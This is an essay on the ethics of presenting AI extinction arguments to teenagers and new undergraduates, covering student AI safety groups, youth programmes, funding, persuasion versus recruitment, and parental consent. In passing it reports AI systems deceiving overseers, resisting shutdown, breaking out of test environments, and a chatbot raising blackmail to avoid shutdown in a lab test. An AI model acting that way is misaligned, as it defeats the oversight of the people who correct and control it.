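# Ethical standards for presenting AI catastrophe arguments to minors and first-year students

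## Who presents AI catastrophe arguments to young people, and what is in dispute

An AI catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Teachers, student societies, campaign groups and video makers present such arguments to teenagers and new undergraduates, and some also ask them to sign a petition, spend a summer on the issue or change degree. The ethics of this outreach draws on older debates about teaching controversial subjects, protecting children and recruiting on campus. It also faces a difficulty mostly absent from those debates, because adults who have spent years on the claim still disagree about whether it is the most important thing a young person could hear or frightening speculation. People therefore have to decide how to present it without first settling whether it is true.

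Minors are people under 18. First-year students are usually 17 to 19 and in most countries are already adults, though often only by a few months. Here, an organiser is anyone who runs a class, club, course, event, channel or campaign that presents these arguments.

### The argument and the doubts

In rough outline, the argument is that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. AI already helps to build new AI, and if that help keeps growing, progress could become too fast for anyone to follow or correct. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system aims that its makers would endorse, which researchers call the alignment problem. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, because shutdown would keep it from achieving those aims. People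 could also use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple infrastructure, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* includes this danger alongside loss of control. Competition makes companies reluctant to stop, because each expects a less careful rival to take the lead if it does. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die.

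Skeptics dispute different parts of the argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, holds that agents built on language models (programs that repeatedly ask a model what to do next and carry out the answer) cannot become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. He sees the danger in a narrow class of agents that companies run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and could stop building tomorrow. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though the catastrophe argument concerns later systems. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in universities and industry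 saw no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, objects that the subject draws attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe, known as p(doom), range from near zero to near certainty, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who gives one himself, calls all such figures guesses.

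### Where young people meet it

Reporters have scrutinized university AI safety groups most closely. These student societies teach about risks from advanced AI and often help members into related work. In 2023 the Anchorage Daily News found such groups, most of them new, on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, paid leaders at many of them. It had put nearly half a billion dollars into building a supply of people to work against rogue AI. Undergraduate leaders on its university fellowship could receive up to $80,000 a year, with another $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could claim expenses of up to $100,000 a year. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways to do good, was behind much of this.

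The groups' main offering is the introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course for newcomers that lasts several weeks. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped to start Stanford's group in 2022, drew the plan as a tree in which a broad group of students was the soil and organisers would "funnel" the most promising up the trunk. He meant to prioritise students and to avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who did not share the group's outlook. An email to Stanford's student lists advertised a seminar for course credit, with free bubble tea at the introduction. It mentioned the prospect of human extinction but not EA. About 100 students had completed the group's discussions by mid-2023.

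Stanford also had a faculty-taught course for first-year students on preventing human extinction. Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, ran it from 2018, and Open Philanthropy later gave them more than $1.5 million to launch a research initiative on the subject. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but found that some were already more drawn to the idea of a machine that destroys humanity. Luby reorganized the AI lessons to emphasize imminent risks, while Edwards continued to rank climate change as the bigger threat. Students on the course heard from two qualified adults who disagreed, which a reading group led by a slightly older student can rarely offer.

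By 2026 at least some of the groups were well established. Georgia Tech reported in April that more than 70 students each semester take its AI Safety Initiative's six-week fellowship, and that alumni have gone to Anthropic, the policy institute RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. The university's news office wrote the article, so its praise is weak evidence, and it doesn't name a funder. It quotes the group's co-director, Yixiong Hao, on why he runs it: "I have higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems".

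Residential programmes present the same material over several days. In 2023 the Global Challenges Project hosted three-day workshops on existential risk for students and paid their expenses. Its homepage told visitors they were right to be sceptical. Summer programmes for school pupils use a similar format with younger participants, who depend on the organisers for beds, meals and company as well as ideas.

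Campaign groups mostly reach young people through video, and their funding for it is more recent. Everything on the YouTube channel of the British nonprofit ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained established creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. None of these sponsors specifically targets minors, but they seek out science educators, whose audiences presumably include many minors. On the opposing side, Meta, OpenAI and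 allies of President Trump fund political committees that attack the "doomers".

School lessons are usually publicly funded, and the law usually requires pupils to attend, so a pupil cannot leave a lesson the way a viewer can close a video.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it works under, but did not call it fake, and he objected to private companies deciding alone to take such a risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe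 AI could kill all humans". Hubinger estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Fortune (2026) put the views above 150 million two days after he posted. Insiders had said much the same before to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic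 in February 2026. He attributes the difference partly to the public having since turned against data centres, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep running into it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a teacher could usefully explain to sixteen-year-olds that the view count doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

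Critics suspected the warning was marketing because Anthropic was weeks from its stock-market listing. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. That addresses the suspicion about him, but not about colleagues who stayed. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Fortune criticized the post's presentation because it left people anxious and with no idea what to do. That criticism holds however likely catastrophe is, and it applies more strongly to children.

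Before September, an organiser who raised the subject with a fifteen-year-old might well have been the first to do so, and had to justify raising it. But if a pupil has already seen the post, an adult who says nothing leaves it as the pupil's only account of the subject.

### How schools and parents responded

Schools were already arguing over the use of AI as a classroom tool. The day before Coxon's post, Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported educators' warnings that sweeping bans would deprive pupils with special needs and English learners of some useful software. The extinction headlines fed into that argument. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, suggested that they might prompt schools to pause and review the technology more carefully, while Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, feared that blanket bans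 would take early reading help away from children who need it. Neither suspending classroom AI nor keeping it does much for a pupil who lies awake worrying about extinction.

Advice on what to tell pupils varied. Baule (2026), in *Beyond the Panic*, urged school leaders to place alarm about AI within the long history of panics over new technology. That history is worth teaching, but calling the alarm a "panic" assumes it is unfounded, and the fact that earlier scares faded does not show whether this warning resembles them. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, published in *Time*, worried that dark talk about AI was obscuring what had begun to go right.

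The most concrete guidance came from an Atlanta opinion piece, Bernard and McNall's *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (2026). It tells teachers to ask a frightened child what they have heard and which part bothers them, help the child name the feeling, answer briefly and leave the conversation open. Bernard and McNall say "Don't worry about it" backfires because the child learns not to bring that adult the worry next time. They offer no study for this, and McNall's company supplies character-education programmes to schools, but the advice seems sensible. Their model answer is less sensible, because it tells the child that some of the smartest people are worried too and that this is exactly why they are slowing down and adding safety checks. Both companies did pause some evaluations after the summer's break-outs while they added monitoring, but Coxon's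 complaint was that they were racing, and Axios described them that same week as going full speed ahead. A twelve-year-old who looks this up will find that the adult offered comfort in place of an accurate answer, and may stop bringing worries to that adult, as Bernard and McNall warn.

Parents had no prepared response to warnings of AI catastrophe. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes how Molly Kinder came across the warnings while walking home from dropping her children at elementary school. Kinder had worked at the Brookings Institution and founded an organisation on AI's effects on society, yet she reacted as a mother rather than as a policy expert, according to *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish digest of the CNN story. She now wants mothers to organise against catastrophic risk. Liz Black, a writer outside Philadelphia,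 had thought for a long time about climate change before having a child, but not at all about superintelligent machines. The fear of them now keeps coming back to her. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to press her representatives to halt AI development.

The digest also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. Earlier in the year, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked that risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. Both results can be right, because people can believe in a danger and seldom think about it. So parents are as much an audience for these arguments as their children are, and a parent who signs a permission form may be frightened or already a campaigner.

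### Truth and protection

Organisers should tell young people the truth about their future, but they should not frighten, steer or recruit people who cannot yet weigh the arguments. Most disputes in this field come from the conflict between these duties.

People who stress telling the truth point out that a sixteen-year-old will live through whatever happens, and is about to choose subjects and perhaps a career on assumptions that many adults privately doubt. They argue that when senior staff at AI companies speak as Hubinger did, an adult who keeps quiet is deciding for the young person. People who stress protection reply that hardly anyone can check the claim. Axios' editors conceded that the warnings were impossible to validate, though they argued that it would be reckless to ignore insiders who see unreleased models. A teenager has less to go on than an editor and will mostly trust the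 speaker, who may control a grade, a free trip or a place in a close group of friends.

The two camps disagree less about what is true than they seem to. Even Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophe within the decade below 50%, and researchers inside a laboratory can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty. Axios suggested that people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft, taken as a whole, had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An organiser can therefore repeat a researcher's number exactly and still mislead a class. Once both sides accept this, the remaining disagreement is whether young people need to be able to weigh a claim before they hear it or can learn to weigh it by hearing it.

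### Informing, persuading and recruiting

Much of the heated disagreement comes from treating informing, persuading and recruiting as the same act. An organiser who informs wants listeners to understand the claim and the reasons for and against it. One who persuades wants them to believe it, and one who recruits wants them to commit their time, name, money or career. As a rough test, an organiser who aims to inform would consider a session successful even if a student understood everything and left unconvinced.

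Hank Green, the YouTube presenter behind SciShow, comes close to informing on his personal channel, where he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He himself leans toward thinking the fear of AI catastrophe is silly. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI risk, is a clear example of persuasion. One of his videos covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to avoid it. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Hao's remark about convincing smart people describes recruiting, as does Mukobi's tree.

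The ethical standards get stricter from informing to persuading to recruiting. Informing requires accuracy about how strong the evidence is and who disputes it, and some care with distress. In a classroom, this is called non-directive teaching, which leaves the question open, while directive teaching aims to bring students to a particular answer. Persuasion is an ordinary part of public life, and campaigners speaking to adults don't have to give the other side equal time. They do have to be open about their aim and funding, and use a title that the evidence supports. Persuasion on an open question is far harder to defend when the audience is pupils who aren't allowed to leave the room. Recruiting needs further justification even if every premise of the argument is true, because the size of a danger does not show that a particular student should give up their degree to fight it. Students being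 recruited need time to decide, an easy way to refuse, and advice from someone with no stake in their decision. If the student is a minor, a parent also needs to know what is going on.

Organisers often do all of these in one evening. Mukobi's email explained a risk, pressed its urgency and invited students into a group that planned to move the best of them into deeper involvement. An introductory fellowship can begin as a reading course and end with job advice from the same friendly facilitator, without anyone being insincere. Hao told the university's news office what he was doing, and nothing suggests that he hides it from members. But a first-year student who attends a general meeting out of curiosity may not have read the interview, so Hao would need to explain it there.

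## The case for and against outreach to school students

Most of the evidence about outreach to school students comes from effective altruists, who were visiting schools years before AI risk made headlines. Their lessons covered human extinction alongside charity, farm animals and careers, so the results are only indirect evidence about presenting AI catastrophe arguments to students.

### What the school projects achieved

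In 2019 Catherine Low, who had taught at a girls' school in New Zealand, published *High School EA Outreach*, a collection of reports from people who had tried outreach to school students. The Run to Better Days had the widest reach. It was an annual relay along the Australian coast whose runners, mostly medical students, stopped at schools to talk about world poverty. From 2012 they spoke to 35,000 people, about 70% of them pupils. The organisers knew of two people who had been greatly affected by a talk, and both were at university when they heard it.

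Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which Low later managed, tried several methods. In 2016 it recruited eleven university students in six countries to start groups in schools, but no group formed. It also asked pupils to run clubs themselves. Ninety-eight people had an introductory call with a mentor, but only 21 pupils filled in the survey at the end of the course, though the team guessed that about four times as many had finished. In 2018 SHIC sent paid instructors into schools, mostly around Vancouver, where they gave 106 workshops to 2,580 participants. Of the 20 teachers who answered a survey, 19 were satisfied. SHIC then invited several hundred pupils to advanced workshops outside school. Seventeen expressed interest, five came to the first workshop and two of those five came to the next. The team cared most about pupils' further involvement, and *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*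 (Bullock and Low, 2019) gives the lack of it as the reason for stopping.

Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, added up everything in Low's collection. By his count, more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career plans when they otherwise would not have. Another ten to twenty had eaten less meat or raised money for recommended charities.

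Some readers of Bullock and Low objected that SHIC's failure to measure an effect did not show that it had none. The objection is fair, and Baxter Bullock thought the effects might show only years later, when a former pupil chose a degree or spent an inheritance. SHIC also judged its lessons by pupils' further involvement, which is a measure of recruiting, so a lesson that only informed pupils would have counted as a disappointment.

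Low's own classes did better than the visits. She taught 16-hour courses to 41 senior pupils. Two kept up a visible interest, and one gave up medicine for microbiology to work on global health risks. Low concluded that she succeeded because the pupils already knew her and she stayed around afterwards, but that closeness also makes it harder for a pupil to say no.

At one school, two teachers told the SHIC instructors that the section on existential risk was too alarmist for 14-year-olds. The team was less worried, because many pupils already thought extinction was much more likely than specialists did and so might have found the lesson reassuring. Expert opinion has become less reassuring since Hubinger's estimate, however. No parent or pupil complained, but the instructors usually left after one to three sessions, and only 58 of the 662 pupils they emailed three months later began the follow-up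 survey, so they would have missed most cases of lasting worry.

How easily pupils are persuaded is harder to judge. Sebastian Becker gave six lessons to a class of 10- and 11-year-olds in a poor part of England and let them choose a charity for £50 of his own money. Most favoured PlayPumps at first, but after the lessons they voted overwhelmingly for the Against Malaria Foundation. He was surprised at how susceptible they were. They could have voted that way because they weighed the evidence or because they followed a teacher they liked. But a former SHIC volunteer recalled eighth graders who asked whether eating less meat would just make it cheaper for everyone else.

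SHIC usually left the words "effective altruism" out of its lessons, partly so that teachers and parents would not think it was recruiting for a movement. The team admitted that pupils therefore couldn't easily look up where the ideas came from. One reader called the omission mildly dishonest, which seems fair, since SHIC judged itself by how many pupils explored those ideas further.

### Programmes for selected teenagers

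Summer camps worked with far fewer pupils and chose them carefully. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) takes about 30 a year, many of them stars of mathematics competitions. Paul Christiano was its programme manager in 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave $304,000 for the camp. Open Philanthropy hoped the camp would make pupils more aware of EA and of risks from advanced AI, but conceded in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) that the effect on people still at school was difficult to assess. The Future of Life Institute had already backed a version of the camp with classes on choosing a career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". According to Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, an appeal for donations, the 2026 camp offered ten free days with AI safety classes and guest talks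 from companies including Anthropic.

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) followed the same model for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* that it expected the camp to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". It later gave ESPR $4,715,000 under its work on global catastrophic risks. The Atlas Fellowship offered participants the most, promising about 100 people aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. The scholarship fell to $10,000 in the second year, when the optional classes included risk from artificial general intelligence. According to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry, Atlas had received $10 million from two funders by mid-2022 and stopped in November 2023.

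Leaf, which began in Britain in 2021, ran the closest thing to a controlled test. Its director, Jamie Harris, had taught SHIC's material at a sixth-form college. Three months after a residential programme in 2023, he compared the teenagers he had accepted with those he had narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between the groups. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) reports that the accepted group had changed for the better in some ways, but by less than Harris had hoped given the cost. Harris also mentioned anecdotal signs that some participants in an earlier programme had felt overwhelmed. He replaced residential courses with online ones, which cost about £250 for each pupil who completed the fullest version.

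The online model grew quickly. In winter 2026 Leaf enrolled 368 teenagers from 3,901 applicants in five-week courses on mathematics and morality, biology, history, and the dangers of AI. Of those who finished as full participants, 82.5% said their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. Leaf now also houses Non-Trivial, a research programme for teenagers that accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants for its early 2026 course. Non-Trivial's feedback and anonymous forms contained no reports of harm from its content, ideology or personal dynamics. This is encouraging, but forms are a poor way to hear from the 115 who did not finish.

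As well as teaching, these programmes supply people to other organisations. In 2026 Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* invited organisations recruiting for places or jobs to use Leaf's database of former students, and reported more than 1,500 individual referrals that year. More than 40 alumni had held some role at an EA or AI safety organisation, such as Redwood Research or PauseAI. A question on the application forms also brought partners such as 80,000 Hours more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions, and the programmes rejected most of the teenagers who applied. None of this is improper in itself, but a sixteen-year-old should be able to find out before applying that the course is also a way into a network.

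### Shlegeris's case for starting earlier

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (2020), who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the view of many effective altruists that school outreach didn't work. He argued that the failed projects had been brief and had chosen pupils by little except age. He thought a few videos or talks for a few hundred random university students would have done no better, and nobody concludes from this that university groups are useless. He recommended that organisers look for schools and competitions with many suitable pupils and keep in touch with those pupils for weeks or months, as the best university groups do.

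He listed several advantages of youth. People seem harder to recruit once they reach their thirties. Someone who learns early to think carefully about doing good has longer to practise and may make better decisions along the way. Teenagers have more free time and fewer people competing for their attention. At a workshop he ran, about two-thirds of a small group of newly involved people said they had heard of EA before they were 18. Most of the committed members he had asked wished they had heard of it that early.

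His list also includes the claim that younger people might be easier to convert because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". This helps a recruiter, but anyone who wants a young person to judge the argument well has a reason to hold back, because the organiser benefits from a weakness that a good teacher tries to correct.

Shlegeris acknowledged several harms, though none seemed decisive to him. He thought early immersion in EA, and especially in the rationality community, which works on clear reasoning and overlaps heavily with AI safety, could leave a teenager isolated and less willing to tolerate ordinary schoolwork. Some people stop doing mathematics for fun because they feel they must learn about AI safety, and he feared this would make them worse thinkers. Others become disoriented by thinking about AI risk at all, and he suspected young people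 were more vulnerable to this. He also found outreach to pupils politically delicate and noted a risk of abuse at in-person events. One commenter replied that the abuse risk deserved more than a brief mention, since ESPR had already had a serious safeguarding failure.

### Pricing a pupil

Shlegeris quantified one drawback, which is that school pupils take longer than university students to start useful work. He supposed that work loses 10% of its value for each year of delay. A pupil starting high school in the United States is about four years younger than a student starting university, so he valued recruiting the pupil at 66% (0.9⁴) of recruiting the student. He added that recruiting pupils might plausibly be 35% cheaper, in which case the value per dollar would be almost exactly the same.

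The table gives the value of recruiting a pupil early as a share of the value of recruiting them at the start of university. This share depends heavily on the discount rate and on how long before university the pupil is recruited.

| Yearly discount | One year earlier | Two years earlier | Four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
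| 30% | 70% | 49% | 24% |

Most of Leaf's early participants were 16 or 17, so the one- and two-year columns fit them better than his four years. This helps his case, but short timelines weaken it. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years should discount later work steeply, and at 30% a year, reaching a 14-year-old is worth about a quarter as much as reaching an 18-year-old. On this reasoning, the people most alarmed about AI have the least reason to recruit the youngest students, unless they are planning for slower development.

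Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, pointed out in the comments that pupils could also lose interest during four years at university, before they do anything. If 10% lose interest each year, the 66% left after the discount falls to 43%.

The larger problem, which better estimates would not fix, is that the calculation omits the pupil's own interests. The only benefit it includes is the work a recruit will eventually do for causes the recruiter favours, and the only cost is the recruiter's. A pupil who listens carefully and decides to become a nurse therefore has a value near zero, and a year lost to dread counts only if it reduces the pupil's later output. Part of the supposed 35% saving presumably comes from the lower standards that Shlegeris mentioned, so the pupil's inexperience is counted as a saving for the recruiter.

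He wrote the sum as one item in a longer list that also includes harm to pupils. Any charity with a limited budget has to compare audiences somehow, and a comparison like his can help it choose between two acceptable projects, but it can't show that either project is acceptable.

### What the commenters disputed

Neel Nanda, who later led research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of AI models, wrote that outreach to school pupils felt more ethically questionable to him than outreach to university students. He thought pupils were more impressionable, especially with people they respect, though he admitted that any line between school and university was somewhat arbitrary. He had attended ESPR at 17 and found it a very positive experience, but he knew people for whom it had been a bad one, more because of the rationality teaching than effective altruism (EA). Another commenter replied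 that somebody will influence teenagers in any case, so effective altruists might as well do it thoughtfully. Nanda answered that people don't ordinarily meet strong, deliberate influence of this kind, and another participant thought EA's values were more all-embracing than most of the alternatives. On catastrophe arguments, Nanda seems to have the stronger case, because few other influences on a teenager's choice of degree involve the survival of humanity. His point doesn't depend on teenagers reasoning badly, only on the speaker having more standing than the listener.

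Hurford warned that successful pupils are practised at pleasing people in authority and may endorse a view enthusiastically without holding it very firmly. This is a problem for the evidence on outreach as well as for its ethics. SHIC's staff had the same worry about their surveys, in which pupils' stated values shifted after a workshop. Organisers may therefore mistake politeness for agreement when pupils seem keen and give positive feedback.

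Another commenter, tamgent, asked what parents would think if a teenager gave away pocket money or changed career plans because of something an effective altruist had written. The concern was mainly reputational, since angry parents could make things harder for the next organiser. That is a reason to avoid being caught out by parents, but it does little to settle whether they are entitled to know.

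The longest argument over a single word was about "convert". Darius Meissner advised against it, and Shlegeris defended it as standard marketing language. Ryan Carey pointed out that marketers use it for a specific action such as a purchase, so readers would take it here in its religious sense. Another participant thought the word was especially dangerous when discussing school pupils, given the number of cults and near-cults that had arisen in neighbouring communities. While the others discussed how to recruit, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said he preferred to give people information that helps them make better decisions by their own standards.

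Todd also doubted that EA had much to tell pupils, who can get advice anywhere to go to a good university, keep their options open with quantitative subjects and do interesting projects. He thought EA's advice added far more when someone was choosing a cause to work on. Others answered that hearing about EA early lets people pick a degree that suits their aims, and Todd agreed that four more years to think about causes could be worth a lot. Marisa Jurczyk saw this as the best reason for approaching pupils, but worried that they might blindly follow recommendations into work they disliked or weren't good at.

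The survey data Todd cited is easy to misread. He first wrote that people who joined EA at 18 were on average no more engaged than those who joined at 40, then corrected this in 2021 to say they were substantially more engaged. David Moss, who analysed the 2019 survey, found that engagement peaked among those who had joined at 20. People who joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who joined at 22 or 23, and too few respondents had joined at 15 or 16 to conclude much. Fewer than 5% of respondents had heard of EA before 18, far below the show of hands at the workshop. The survey also reached only people who were still involved, so it misses teenagers who joined, were hurt and left.

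Testimony from people who valued their early contact has the same selection bias, but it deserves weight. In *Interviews with former EA teens*, Arun Jose, who encountered the ideas at 13, thought his life would have been much worse without them. Another, Nathan, had gone from having few friends to many. A professor who had come across Peter Singer's work in a second-hand textbook was more cautious. The professor said that people under about 25 are still finding themselves and are prone to extremism, and that a rule of always doing the most good could make them unhappy.

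In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey wrote that outreach to people under 20 always made him cringe because it felt like targeting the naive, but that he would have benefited significantly from hearing about EA as a teenager. In *The road you might want to take*, a young member wrote that joining had felt like a "no-brainer" when they were uncertain about life after school. They thought less prescriptive talk would have been better for their mental health, which discussions of AI safety in particular had probably made worse, and asked programmes such as Leaf and Non-Trivial to take more care.

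### Seeking pupils out and answering them

The general case for outreach is that young people have a stake in the future and many of them have already heard claims about AI catastrophe without context. Laura, one of the former EA teenagers, added that morally serious teenagers will find a cause, such as climate activism or socialism, so they will not stay uncommitted if organisers stay away. Organisers who wait for questions also leave out pupils who have no knowledgeable adult to ask.

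Opponents can accept nearly all of the case for outreach and still object to seeking out minors on behalf of a cause. A pupil who asks a teacher whether AI could kill everyone has chosen the subject and the moment, and the teacher has nothing to gain from one answer over another. But when an organiser advertises to gifted sixteen-year-olds, the organiser has chosen them, usually for what they might contribute, and has an interest in how they respond, even if the teacher and the organiser say the same things about AI.

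Real programmes blur the distinction, since Leaf's students apply of their own accord and a school may invite a speaker because its pupils have been asking, but it is clearer in admissions. Every pupil has the same stake in human survival, yet Leaf and Non-Trivial turned away more than 85% of applicants in each of their large 2026 intakes, partly based on puzzle tests. This selection reflects a belief that a few very able people will do a disproportionate share of the useful work, not a judgement about who has the most at stake. Leaf also lets every applicant work through a course alone, as 1,127 people did in the first two intakes of 2026, and that part of its work fits the argument from young people's stake in the future. The selective part rests on the world's need for talent, and organisers should tell teenagers that this is why they are being offered a place before they accept.

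## Age, consent and the role of parents

A teenager who knows why a programme is offering them a place can meaningfully accept or decline it. Whether a parent must also consent depends on what the programme is asking for. Parents reasonably expect a say in activities such as a camp, a protest or a video call with an adult. Collecting a name, an email address or survey answers is a use of personal data, and in many countries the law sets the age at which a young person can agree to that alone. Listening to an argument ordinarily needs no consent from anyone. Schools don't ask for parents' permission before a history lesson about Hiroshima, and the fact that AI is a frightening subject isn't enough reason to treat it differently.

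### Hearing an argument

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) contains the clearest statement of a young person's right to information. It covers people under 18 unless their country's law makes them adults sooner. Article 13 gives the child freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A government may limit that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Convention binds governments, not clubs and charities, and the United States has never ratified it, so organisers can treat it only as a guide.

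Article 17 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to ensure that children can get material from a diversity of sources and to encourage guidelines that protect them from material injurious to their well-being. Both sides of the dispute over catastrophe arguments can therefore cite it. The standard of diverse sources also applies to campaigners, since a class that has watched only one advocacy group's film has had a single source.

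Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to respect parents' right to give a child "appropriate direction and guidance" in keeping with the child's "evolving capacities". This guidance concerns how children use their own rights, so parents' authority over what their children hear weakens as the children grow up, though the article sets no ages. Article 14 applies the same principle to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, which may be the closer comparison when a group offers a teenager a whole way of deciding what to do with their life.

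Under Article 12, children who can form their own views may express them on everything that affects them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. *AI Is Changing Teens’ Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026), co-written by a high school senior, recommends something similar for AI policy, with teenage advisory councils and more young people testifying to committees, both with pay and safeguards. The paper is about chatbots, but the case for giving young people a voice is no weaker when the subject is extinction. An organiser could start by asking pupils what they want to know before planning the session. Putting a frightened fifteen-year-old on camera to repeat the organiser's message would not count as giving them a voice.

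A classroom talk meant to inform therefore needs no parental consent. It does need the school's consent, because pupils can't leave and parents rely on the school to decide who addresses them. That consent means little if the head teacher doesn't know that the speaker belongs to a movement and hopes to interest pupils in it. This is another reason to object to SHIC's habit of leaving out the words "effective altruism".

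A short note home beforehand is still a good idea. Parents can then ask their children about the lesson, and the parent of a very anxious child can speak to the teacher. Sometimes one parent's complaint will stop the lesson, but the school can reduce that risk by making clear that it is informing parents, not asking their permission. A note about the lesson does not cover a speaker collecting email addresses or inviting pupils to a march at the end.

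### Agreeing to an activity

English law has a test for when a child can agree to something without a parent. It comes from a case Victoria Gillick brought in 1982 to stop doctors giving contraceptive advice or treatment to under-16s without parental consent. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985, where Lord Scarman wrote that "parental right yields to the child's right to make his own decisions" once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to decide the matter. He said a girl had to understand the advice and also be mature enough to understand what it involved.

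Lawyers call a child who passes this test "Gillick competent", and professionals now use the idea outside medicine, for instance when a child wants therapy or has strong views about where to live. *Gillick competence and Fraser guidelines* (2022), from the British children's charity NSPCC, says there is no fixed list of questions for assessing competence. The adult considers how well the child understands the advantages, risks, long-term effects and alternatives, and whether the child can explain their reasoning. A child may be competent to make one decision but not another. According to Child Protection Resource's *How do children ‘consent’?*, most 14-year-olds would be competent on a wide range of issues.

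By that standard, most 14-year-olds could agree to an online reading course, but far fewer could agree to rearrange their school subjects around preventing extinction, because they would have to weigh consequences and alternatives that specialists dispute. The NSPCC also warns that consent isn't valid if someone is pressuring or influencing the young person. This is most sensibly read as excluding influence strong enough to replace the teenager's own judgement, since a literal reading would rule out almost any decision a teenager makes after a persuasive talk.

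Gillick competence is also an awkward test for organisers who seek out members, because they have an interest in finding those members competent to join. The judges had in mind a doctor whom a girl had approached and who gained nothing from her answer. A teacher, school counsellor or parent would be a better judge than the organiser.

The American rules on research with children start from the opposite presumption, that researchers ordinarily need a parent's permission as well as the child's assent. The federal regulations define assent as affirmative agreement (eCFR, *§ 46.402 Definitions*), so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The rules do not cover summer camps, but they suit a residential programme well, because a young person living and studying among strangers needs both a parent who knows where they are and a way to say no for themselves.

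A minor's own assent matters more now that some parents are themselves frightened or campaigning about AI risk. A father who has read the warnings may sign his son up for an AI safety camp that the son dreads. Programme staff should ask the son whether he wants to go, without his father in the room, and ask again if the plan changes after he arrives.

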